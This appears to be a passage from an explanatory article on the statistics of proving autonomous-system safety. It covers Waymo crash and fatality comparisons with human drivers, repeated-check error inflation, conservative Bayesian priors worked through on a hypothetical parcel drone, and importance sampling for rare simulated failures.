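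One way to test a conclusion is to calculate how wrong the benchmark would have to be to reverse it. For serious crashes in all five areas together, the one-sided upper bound is 0.029 per million miles, so the human rate would have to be about a seventh of the published figure to reverse the conclusion. In Austin, a 16% error would overturn even the one-sided result, and Waymo has already adjusted other benchmarks by about that much.

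The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how the researchers arrived at the 68% reduction mentioned in the first section. They collected crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They put 22% in that group, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo's driverless cars.

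The Poisson interval for 64 crashes is about 49 to 82, which makes the reduction roughly 60% to 76%. This interval does not include the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. If they had classed 50% more crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been about 53%, below the interval.

IIHS and Waymo report similar reductions in injuries, 81% and 82%. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These two figures cover different types of crash and different years, so they do not contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the first would think the reduction was much smaller than a reader who saw only the second. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but cautioned that the sample was small.

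### Deaths

Nobody has a comparable result for deaths, which are far rarer. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and by RAND's main result, as Zhao and colleagues restate it, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Google had offered Congress 1.4 million miles of road tests as evidence of safety, about a two-hundredth of that distance. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the RAND study as an argument that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers will not be enough.

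A precise estimate requires many more miles than a bound. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, because 1.96 divided by the square root of 96 is 0.2. At the human rate, that means about 8.8 billion miles. This difference explains some of the disagreement about how much driving is enough. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* argues that confidence in a lower death rate will take billions of miles. That is true for measuring the rate or proving a small improvement, but showing that a much safer fleet is no worse than human drivers takes hundreds of millions.

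Around mid-2024, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman applied the same arithmetic to Waymo in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He took one fatal crash per 100 million miles as the human rate, which requires 300 million miles without a death. Waymo was then providing about 50,000 paid rides a week. At five to seven miles a ride, it would have needed roughly 20 years to drive that far.

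Koopman based the forecast on the deployment rate at the time, but Waymo has since grown much larger. By June 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, its cars would cover 300 million miles in less than a year and a half, and Waymo's total should have passed 300 million in the late summer of 2026.

The record now includes two fatal crashes involving a Waymo, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (January 2026). One was the San Francisco pile-up. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. Two fatal crashes change the 3 in the formula to 6.3, which raises Koopman's requirement from 300 million miles to about 630 million. Waymo would reach that total in the spring of 2028 if it drove 4 million miles a week with no further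 fatal crash.

A benchmark that counts vehicles in fatal crashes gives a much earlier date. Waymo's count goes up whenever one of its cars is in a fatal crash, but Koopman's benchmark counts each crash once, however many vehicles were in it. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. The Argument calculates that American vehicles are involved in a fatal crash about once per 56 million miles. Against that figure, two fatal crashes would require about 353 million miles, which Waymo would reach in late 2026. But the 56 million figure is a national average that includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its city driving with national figures.

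The question was still open at the mileage in the June data. The Argument's benchmark implies that human drivers would have been involved in nearly five fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, with about a 14% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's count of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, was still three, so there might have been a third fatal crash that The Argument didn't count. If so, the relevant figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is 29%.

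Koopman has proposed a different count, which divides the deaths in each fatal crash among the vehicles involved. The Argument quotes a total of 0.47 deaths for Waymo on this basis, made up of a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash. This makes the number comparable with national deaths per mile, but the exact Poisson interval applies only to whole events. An analyst who wants an interval can instead count involvements or use a method designed for weighted events.

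Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will compare its own record with them once its calculations show that it could detect a difference. Until then, it points to its serious-injury figures and to simulations of past fatal crashes.

The main dispute is whether less severe crashes can settle the matter. In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety of robotaxis remained unknown. The Argument replied that researchers normally choose a more common outcome when one is too rare to study, and that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. The Argument is clearly right that Waymo's cars crash less often.

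For deaths, the argument also depends on the death rate falling roughly in line with the injury rate, which is less certain. Waymo has reduced injury crashes between vehicles at intersections by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes by only 48%. The remaining crashes are therefore a different mix, which may be more or less deadly. Waymo's two fatal crashes also appear to be among its three serious ones, whereas the benchmarks suggest that about one in twelve serious crashes is fatal for human drivers. This is weak evidence, because there were only three crashes and a speeding human was responsible for one of them, but it is a reason not to apply the 95% reduction to deaths. The best guess is still that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Koopman expects it to take years to find out how safety will turn out at scale.

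### Checking growing data repeatedly

All the intervals so far assume that somebody fixed the amount of exposure in advance and calculated the interval once. In practice, data arrive continuously and people check them repeatedly, which gives a claim several chances to succeed by luck.

Suppose the drone's makers plan to check at 300,000 hours. If there has been an unrecovered loss by then, they will keep flying until 474,000 hours, when a record with one loss would meet the limit. If there has been a second, they will continue to 630,000 hours, when a record with two would meet it. A drone whose loss rate is exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Under this plan, it has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third, for a total of 9.4%. That is nearly double the figure the makers would state in their assurance case, and every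 further check would add to it.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With three checks, each gets 1.67%, and the makers would need about 409,000 failure-free hours, instead of 300,000, to pass at the first one. They could also commit to a single check. Either way, they have to write down the plan before the flights begin.

Waymo has released new figures roughly every quarter since September 2024. Three recent releases show how the serious-crash result has changed. The December count comes from the 35 fewer crashes Waymo reported at the time, and the March count comes from a difference of 47.

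| Data to | Miles (millions) | Reduction | Crashes implied | One-sided 95% upper bound, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 92% | 3 | 0.045 |
| March 2026 | 220 | 94% | 3 | 0.035 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 95% | 3 | 0.029 |

The reduction grew from 92% to 95% because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without a fourth serious crash. That does not show that the cars improved, because even if their true rate had stayed at three per 170.7 million miles, they would have had a 17% chance of driving that far without another serious crash. The upper bound on the rate fell by more than a third over the same period, so we do know more about the rate than before.

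According to CleanTechnica, Jonathan Slotkin wrote a New York Times article comparing Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. Before such a trial starts, researchers normally set a stricter threshold for early checks, but Waymo's releases have no such rule. This makes no practical difference for serious crashes overall, because human drivers would have had 58 where Waymo had three, and no plausible number of checks could produce that gap by luck. Waymo also publishes on the regulator's reporting timetable, so it does not choose a flattering moment.

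Choosing among several outcomes can raise the chance of a lucky result in the same way. Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its public page in June 2025, saying that California's records miss many minor crashes. The page now focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo kept the police-reported results in its downloadable files, so anyone can check whether the change made its safety record look better.

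Repeated checks do matter in Austin. The 2.8% chance in the table applies to one city examined once, but Waymo's data cover five areas and arrive every quarter. If Waymo had divided the 5% among just the three areas with no serious crashes, Austin's 2.8% would have been above the resulting threshold of 1.67%. Austin would need less than 1.5 million more miles without a serious crash to pass the ordinary two-sided test, and Waymo's cars there may well have driven that far within weeks of the June cut-off. Waiting for the next release and then reporting Austin as a success at 95% confidence would overstate the evidence.

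## Adding earlier evidence through Bayesian inference

The drone's makers would need about 300,000 hours without an unrecovered loss to support their limit from flights alone, and they have 100,000. But they knew a good deal about version 3 before it took off, because engineers had reviewed the design, run the software in simulation and watched version 2 fly. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the flight record. An assessor first expresses the knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a drone with that rate would have produced the observed record, and rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. The result is the posterior, which gives an updated probability for each rate.

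Suppose the assessor thinks that only two rates are possible. With 90% probability, the drone has 5 unrecovered losses per million hours, and with 10% probability it has slightly more than the limit of 10 per million. The chance of 100,000 clean hours is 60.7% at the lower rate and 36.8% at the higher one, so the calculation is

0.9 × 0.607 = 0.546

0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037

0.546 / (0.546 + 0.037) = 93.7%

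The probability that the drone meets its limit has risen from 90% to 93.7%. The 95% in the previous section was not the probability that the drone meets its limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings.

### Updating a rate with a Gamma prior

A real failure rate could take any value, so assessors usually describe the prior with a curve. The common choice is the Gamma distribution, whose height at a rate λ is proportional to

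λ^(α − 1) × exp(−βλ)

The assessor chooses α and β, and the average rate under this prior is α/β. If the drone then has n failures in t hours, the posterior is another Gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + t in place of β. Its average is

expected rate = (α + n) / (β + t)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of α failures in β hours. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the result as an average of the prior rate and the observed rate, weighted by β and t respectively, so the prior matters less as the robot works more hours.

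For example, suppose version 2 of the drone lost its position three times in 50,000 hours, and the assessor considers it similar enough to version 3 to use that record as the prior. Version 3 lost its position four times in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then 7 losses in 150,000 hours, or 47 per million hours. The middle 95% of the posterior, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 19 to 87 per million hours. Given the prior and the evidence, the true rate lies inside this interval with 95% probability.

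The rate of unrecovered losses is harder to estimate because there haven't been any. Before the flights, three assessors might all expect 10 unrecovered losses per million hours and still choose different values of α and β.

| α | β (hours) | Expected rate after 100,000 clean hours, per million | Probability that the rate is within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 | 86% |
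| 10 | 1,000,000 | 9.1 | 66% |

All three priors have the same average and are updated with the same flight data, but only the first leads to accepting the claim at 95%. If there had been 400 failures in ten million hours, the three expected failure rates would be within about 7% of each other. When no failures have been observed, the result depends mostly on the shape of the prior, and few engineers could explain why α should be 0.1 rather than 1.

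People often choose a Gamma or similar distribution as the prior because the mathematics is convenient. Zhao and colleagues object in their 2019 paper on road testing that such a prior usually contains assumptions the assessor never meant to make. An unrepresentative prior can make an assessment too pessimistic or dangerously optimistic, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

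### Stating only part of the prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or a few probabilities instead of a full prior distribution. The assessor then considers every prior that agrees with those probabilities and reports the worst result any of these priors gives.

The method grew out of an argument over licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's computer-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, and regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

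Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could justify this step. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

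y × (1 − x) + x

To treat one in 1,000 as certain, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. Few experts could honestly claim that much.

Even a little successful operation improves the result, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. In one of the paper's examples, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 successful demands.

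Infinitely many priors fit the expert's statement, but Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst one always concentrates the probability at two points. One point is y, so a computer only has to find the other by trying values above y.

### The drone's worst case

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to driverless cars, where an assessor usually wants confidence that a rate is below some limit. The assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the rate is at most ε, a goal stricter than the limit p. After t hours without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the rate is within the limit is

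θ × exp(−εt) / [θ × exp(−εt) + (1 − θ) × exp(−pt)]

Before the flights, the drone's assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 5 per million hours, and states nothing else. With θ = 0.9 and 100,000 clean hours, the formula gives 93.7%, the same figure as in the two-rate example, because those two rates are the worst case. A rate below 5 per million would make the clean record more likely and so support the claim more. A rate far above 10 per million would make the record so unlikely that the flights would nearly rule it out. A drone that only just misses its limit weakens the claim most, because its record looks most like that of a drone that meets it.

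The makers need 95% confidence, so the claim still fails. They would reach it after about 149,000 failure-free hours, roughly half the 300,000 they would need without a prior. The reduction depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 5 per million | Worst-case confidence in the limit after 100,000 clean hours | Clean hours needed for 95% |
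|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 589,000 |
| 80% | 87% | 312,000 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 149,000 |
| 95% | 97% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident in the claim accepts it before the drone has flown. One who starts at 80% needs more flight hours than the rule of three requires, despite having extra knowledge. This is because the rule of three limits the chance that a bad drone passes, while the Bayesian calculation requires enough flight hours to overcome the assessor's initial 20% doubt.

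Road testing shows the same pattern. The RAND calculation in the previous section required 275 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million would be enough for an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million.

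The stated belief also limits what the assessor can conclude, however long the drone flies without a failure. The worst-case prior puts its 90% at 5 per million, so the flights cannot support a claim of any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues concede that most real experts would find this too pessimistic after a long clean record. An expert can avoid this limit by giving some probability to a rate of exactly zero, meaning that the software has no relevant fault. This may be reasonable for a very simple, formally verified program, but hardly for a drone's navigation software.

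### The worst case depends on the question

An assessor could ask for the expected rate of unrecovered losses instead of the confidence that the rate is below a limit. With the same belief and the same flights, the worst-case expected rate is 5.4 per million hours. This is below the limit of 10, so the drone would pass on this measure even though it fails on confidence.

These results are consistent because each question has its own worst-case prior. All of these priors have 90% of their probability at 5 per million, but the remaining 10% is in different places. The question in the last row of the table is how likely a further period without failure is. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved this question in general in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

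| Question | Where the worst-case prior puts the other 10%, per million hours | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate within the limit? | Just above 10 | 93.7% confidence |
| What is the expected rate? | 15.4 | 5.4 per million hours |
| Will the next 100,000 hours be clean? | 12.2 | 59% chance |

An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one question to answer another will get a result that is too optimistic. If the drone's assessor used the worst-case prior for the expected rate to calculate confidence in the limit, the result would be 96.2%, and the drone would wrongly pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows the same mistake in both directions for driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute.

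The makers' claim specifies 95% confidence in a limit, so the relevant answer is 93.7%. A regulator who wanted to predict the average number of unrecovered losses across many fleets would use the expected rate. The makers should choose between these measures before they calculate anything, as they should with one-sided and two-sided bounds.

### What one failure does

Suppose the drone had one unrecovered loss in its 100,000 hours. The assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the rate was at most 5 per million, which allows a rate of zero. In the worst case, that whole 90% was on a rate of exactly zero, which the loss rules out. The worst-case confidence in the limit is then zero, and no amount of later flying can raise it.

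The remedy is to state a lowest plausible failure rate as well. Zhao and colleagues justify one for cars by pointing out that a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. For the drone, the result depends strongly on the lowest rate the assessor chooses.

| Lowest plausible rate, per million hours | Worst-case confidence after one failure in 100,000 hours | Total hours needed for 95%, with no second failure |
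|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 2% | 766,000 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 541,000 |
| 1 | 69% | 339,000 |

A higher floor gives a more favourable result, even though it sounds like a more pessimistic belief. If even an excellent drone fails occasionally, one failure is weaker evidence that this drone is bad. An assessor who raised the floor after seeing the failure could therefore make the claim look much better than it should.

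For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues used a floor of one death per million billion miles. They considered a claim of about four deaths per billion miles for a fleet that has had one death. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion miles, the same as the exact interval in the previous section. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even for an assessor who began 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

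Salako and Muhammad measured how much a result can depend on the shape of a prior. They required about 99% probability that a program would handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, the program first had to handle 4,602 demands without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, and searched all the priors that matched them. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. These three probabilities were the same in both calculations, so the tenfold difference came entirely from details of the prior's shape that an assessor might never have thought about.

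A later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), found that less detailed failure records can produce a more reassuring result. A driverless car's safety monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real hazard. Suppose the prior sets a floor for the total failure rate but not for each type. An assessor who learns that the monitor missed a hazard must allow for the possibility that a good monitor never does so, and the worst-case confidence falls to zero. If the log records only "a failure", without the type, the same method allows confidence to recover.

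Salako and Muhammad recommend a floor for each type of failure, if the evidence supports one. When the log doesn't record the types, they calculate the result for every possible combination and report the lowest. The drone's makers could have the same problem if they did not distinguish a blocked signal from a power fault in their log.

### Two interval estimators for robots

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues developed a method for a robot to update its own failure rates during a mission, and tried it on a simulated underwater robot. The method uses one estimator for events that should happen at most once, such as catastrophic damage, and another for events that recur, such as a failed attempt at a task. Both estimators produce a prior-set interval, the range of the expected rate across all the priors the assessor accepts.

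For one-off events, the assessor divides the possible rates into ranges and gives a probability θᵢ to each. After t hours without the event, the upper end of the interval is the largest possible value of

Σ λᵢ θᵢ exp(−λᵢt) / Σ θᵢ exp(−λᵢt)

where each λᵢ can be anywhere in its own range. The lower end is the smallest value of a similar fraction, in which the assessor may split each θᵢ between the two ends of its range. If the drone's assessor gave 90% to rates up to 5 per million hours, 9% to rates between 5 and 20, and 1% to anything higher, the interval after 100,000 clean hours would be 0.3 to 5.4 per million. With only the original 90% belief, the lower end would be zero.

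Zhao and colleagues tested how the stated beliefs affect this interval. When they gave more probability to the lowest range, the upper end fell faster and further. When the boundaries between the ranges were high relative to the length of the mission, the upper end soon levelled off as time without a failure increased. Part of this levelling comes from a shortcut formula they provide for robots with little computing power. For the drone's single belief, the shortcut gives 5.7 per million instead of 5.4 and never falls below 5.6, whereas the full calculation continues down towards 5.

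For recurring events, the assessor uses Gamma priors but gives a range for each setting: the prior rate λ₀ and the number of hours t₀ that the prior is worth. Each prior in the set leads to an expected rate of

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

The lower end of the interval uses the lowest λ₀, with the highest t₀ if the observed rate n/t is at least that λ₀ and the lowest t₀ otherwise. The upper end uses the highest λ₀, with the highest t₀ if n/t is at most that λ₀ and the lowest t₀ otherwise.

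Suppose experts put the drone's rate of position losses between 20 and 80 per million hours and consider their opinion worth 20,000 to 50,000 hours of flying. After four losses in 100,000 hours, both ends of the updated interval come from counting the opinion as 50,000 hours. The lower end is (1 + 4) / 150,000, or 33 per million hours, and the upper end is (4 + 4) / 150,000, or 53 per million hours.

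In tests with a true rate of 3, the interval narrowed around 3 when the prior range included it. When the range was too high or too low, the estimates still moved towards 3, but slowly if the assessor had given the prior a lot of weight.

### Does the interval contain the true rate?

Zhao and colleagues prove that the interval from their one-off estimator contains the expected rate for every prior that fits the stated beliefs. They call the estimator robust because, they write, the true rate lies inside that interval, but their theorem does not show this. The expected rate is an average over the rates the assessor considers possible, and the true rate can be far from it.

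For the drone, the upper end of the interval is 5.4 unrecovered losses per million hours. If the true rate were 20 per million, the drone would still have a 14% chance of flying 100,000 hours without a loss, in which case the assessor would calculate the same interval. The stated beliefs also allow for a true rate above the interval, with a probability of nearly 10% under some of the accepted priors.

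The estimator for recurring events can also produce an interval that excludes the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 3, the robot's observed rate is also 3, and every prior rate in the set is at least 4. Each expected rate is a weighted average of 3 and a higher prior rate, so it is above 3. The interval gets closer to 3 as the robot works but never includes it.

The width of the interval can mislead as well. In the tests, priors with more weight gave wider intervals. This is because the interval measures disagreement among priors, and priors with almost no weight all lead to nearly the same answer. If the drone's experts considered their opinion worth only an hour of flying, the interval for position losses would shrink to almost exactly 40 per million. But that estimate would still rest on only four losses, a number that chance could have produced from quite different rates.

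The three kinds of interval for the drone's four losses of position are therefore not interchangeable.

| Interval | Losses per million hours | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 11 to 102 | The procedure covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated uses |
| 95% credible interval, with version 2's record as the prior | 19 to 87 | The true rate is inside with 95% probability, if the prior is right |
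| Prior-set interval for the expected rate | 33 to 53 | Every accepted prior gives an expected rate inside |

The prior-set interval is the narrowest because it leaves out the uncertainty that remains under each prior. To include this uncertainty, an assessor can calculate a 95% credible interval for every accepted prior and report the whole span. For the experts' priors, this span is about 11 to 96 per million, almost as wide as the confidence interval. The prior-set interval is still useful for a decision that depends only on the average rate, or for checking whether the experts' disagreement matters. Presenting it in an assurance case as the range in which the true rate lies would be a mistake.

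### Bootstrapping confidence from safe operation

Operators often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out how much confidence this practice can justify. They ask how likely the fleet is to avoid any accident over a certain amount of future operation, rather than whether the failure rate is below a limit.

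In the simplest version, the assessor assigns a probability to the system having no fault that could cause an accident, but makes no assumption about the failure rate if such a fault exists. The worst-case chance of further accident-free operation depends only on that initial probability and the ratio of future to past operation. If the initial probability is 90%, the chance is 94% for a future period five times as long as the past one. If the required chance is 95%, the future period can be up to five times as long as the past one with an initial probability of 92%, equally long with 82%, and half as long with 72%.

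With a fixed fleet, two accident-free months can justify ten more. A growing fleet completes the same amount of operation sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Adding five times the past operation makes the total six times as large, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one year, the assessor can look ahead about 1.45 years instead of five. After five years, the assessor could look ahead 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the factory suddenly doubled its output at that point.

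The parcel drone would benefit less, because its assessor believes only that the rate is probably at most 5 per million hours. Even at that rate, the drone has a 39% chance of an unrecovered loss in the next 100,000 hours, which is why the worst-case chance of another 100,000 clean hours was only 59%. Bishop and colleagues let a system count as effectively fault-free if its failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. If the assessor were 90% sure that the drone's rate was at most 0.1 per million hours, the worst-case chance would rise to 96%.

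The method assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same, or that the operator can show that any changes do not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues consider it suitable for the whole life of a vehicle such as an autonomous mining truck, but only for the early deployment of cars on public roads. A large fleet will eventually have an accident even if it is acceptably safe, and in this version of the method one accident removes all confidence. They defend that response for the early period because, if the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 should cause alarm.

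### Where the prior comes from

The obvious objection is that somebody has to supply the 90% figure, and developers have been badly wrong before. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking. Experts are also poor at judging very small probabilities, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in their 2011 paper.

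Assessors can at least tie the number to evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests starting with the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out after long use to be free of dangerous faults. The best case is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops a vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. For the lowest plausible failure rate, Salako and Muhammad point to earlier tests of the same software and to the best results of comparable systems. They cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which all the detectors made errors. If an assessor isn't willing to rule out lower rates, they advise reducing that rate, to zero if necessary, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

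This kind of check is the best answer to the objection. The drone's makers need 149,000 hours with a starting belief of 90% and 312,000 with one of 80% (see the table of starting beliefs). A reviewer who cannot tell whether the engineering evidence justifies 90% or 80% should not accept a claim that depends on the difference. The assessor must also set the starting belief without using the 100,000 flight hours, or the same flights would count twice.

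A second objection is that a conservative result can be more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian one, as Popov found when he compared a conservative analysis of a driverless car with one that distinguished its operating modes. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee of conservatism holds only among priors applied to the same evidence and the same statistical model. They are right, but this means that a conservative analysis doesn't protect an assessor who has left out relevant evidence or chosen the wrong model. The drone's 93.7%, for example, assumes that the outcome of one flight hour is independent of the outcome of the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes this assumption.

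Justifying a strong enough prior for very demanding targets is an unsolved problem, according to the 2019 road-testing paper. The drone's target is less extreme, and its makers need to fly only about 49,000 more failure-free hours if their reviewers accept the 90% prior. Otherwise, the makers can rely on the flights alone and continue to 300,000 hours, or look for better evidence for the prior.

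## Estimating rare failures by targeted simulation

The drone's makers still need more flight hours without a failure, and they might hope to use simulated hours instead. In a simulator, they can block the satellite signals in a gale as often as they like without endangering anyone. The simplest approach is Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers draw the conditions for each run at random, with the same frequencies as in normal use, and count the failures. This is slow for rare failures because almost every run ends safely.

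If the failure probability is p, the standard error of the estimate after N runs, as a fraction of p, is about

1 / √(N × p)

To estimate a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%, engineers need to observe about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, took about 26 hours to simulate 2,000 short motorway manoeuvres by a commercial self-driving truck. At that speed, one machine would need about 150 years to complete 100 million runs. At the $1.20 an hour they quote for computing, the runs would cost about $1.6 million, and engineers could have to repeat them after a software update.

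### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than in real life and then correcting for the difference. The engineers find the conditions in which failures are likely, sample those conditions more often, and give each run a weight:

weight = probability of these conditions in normal use / probability of these conditions in the test

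For example, if a certain gust is 100 times more common in the test than in normal use, a failure in that gust has a weight of 1/100. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the estimate is unbiased only if the test can produce every failure that could happen in normal use. If the test cannot produce some of them, the estimate will be too low on average, and more runs will not correct this.

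Suppose each run simulates one flight hour of the parcel drone, and a failure is an unrecovered loss of position. The engineers suspect that the drone is in danger when strong gusts coincide with tall buildings blocking the satellite signals. This combination occurs in one flight hour in 10,000. They simulate 1,000 flight hours in these conditions, and the drone fails in 50 of them.

0.0001 × 50/1,000 = 0.000005

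These conditions therefore contribute about 0.000005 failures per hour, half the drone's limit of 0.00001. The exact binomial interval for 50 failures in 1,000 runs is 3.7% to 6.5%, so the contribution is between 0.0000037 and 0.0000065 failures per hour. Ordinary simulation would need 200,000 runs on average to produce one of these failures.

But the claim covers all permitted conditions. Suppose the engineers also simulate 10,000 ordinary hours outside the dangerous region and see no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.0003, which is 60 times the region's contribution and 30 times the limit. The real flights are better evidence about the total, because 100,000 hours without an unrecovered loss put the bound at 0.00003. The makers would need a little over a million failure-free runs outside the region to show by simulation that the total is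 within the limit.

The weights also show how an importance sampling estimate can look stable until a failure occurs somewhere nobody thought to target. If the engineers draw half of 2,000 runs from the dangerous region and half from normal use, a failure inside the region has a weight of about 0.0002, and one outside has a weight of 2. Fifty failures inside give the earlier estimate of 0.000005. A single failure outside would add 0.001, making the estimate about 200 times higher.

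### An upper bound from mixed sampling

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of mixture to derive an upper bound with a stated confidence. The method starts with a set of initial conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, then checks that set against a more detailed simulation.

To find the dangerous part of the set, they use a Gaussian process as a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes little compute to run. It predicts whether an untested starting point will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. They mostly run new simulations from starting points near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, where the prediction is uncertain, and add some random runs in case the model has missed something. They then draw a simple shape around the predicted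 failures.

In the final test, a share α of the runs comes from this shape and the rest from normal use. The runs from normal use ensure that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). With a chance of error β, the upper bound on the failure probability is

weighted average + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound holds even if the surrogate model is poor, although a poor model makes it looser.

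Their first test simulates ten seconds of adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to brake behind another without hitting it. The supposedly safe set assumes hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car brakes at only 3. Dietrich and colleagues estimated the true failure probability at 0.00845 from 100 million ordinary runs. With ten times as many runs, the gap between their bound and this value shrank roughly tenfold, while the gap for an ordinary binomial bound shrank about threefold. Changing α made little difference.

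The other test uses a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which has to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres throughout a five-second flight. With a million runs, 15% of them targeted, and 99.9999% confidence, the bound on the failure probability was 0.0138. The ordinary binomial bound was 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137. The surrogate model missed some of the failures in this test.

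The method works, but both systems failed about 1% of the time, far more often than the drone is allowed to fail. The cruise-control test treated all starting conditions in the set as equally likely, so 0.00845 is not a failure rate in traffic. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound is the main obstacle. At 95% confidence and α = 15%, it is about 10/N, more than three times the 3/N from an ordinary test with no failures. The drone's makers would need about two million runs to get this bound below their limit, even if no run outside the dangerous region failed. They would do better to calculate separate intervals for the two regions and add the upper ends, as in the drone example.

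### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find a failure so that they can fix it, without needing to know how often it happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

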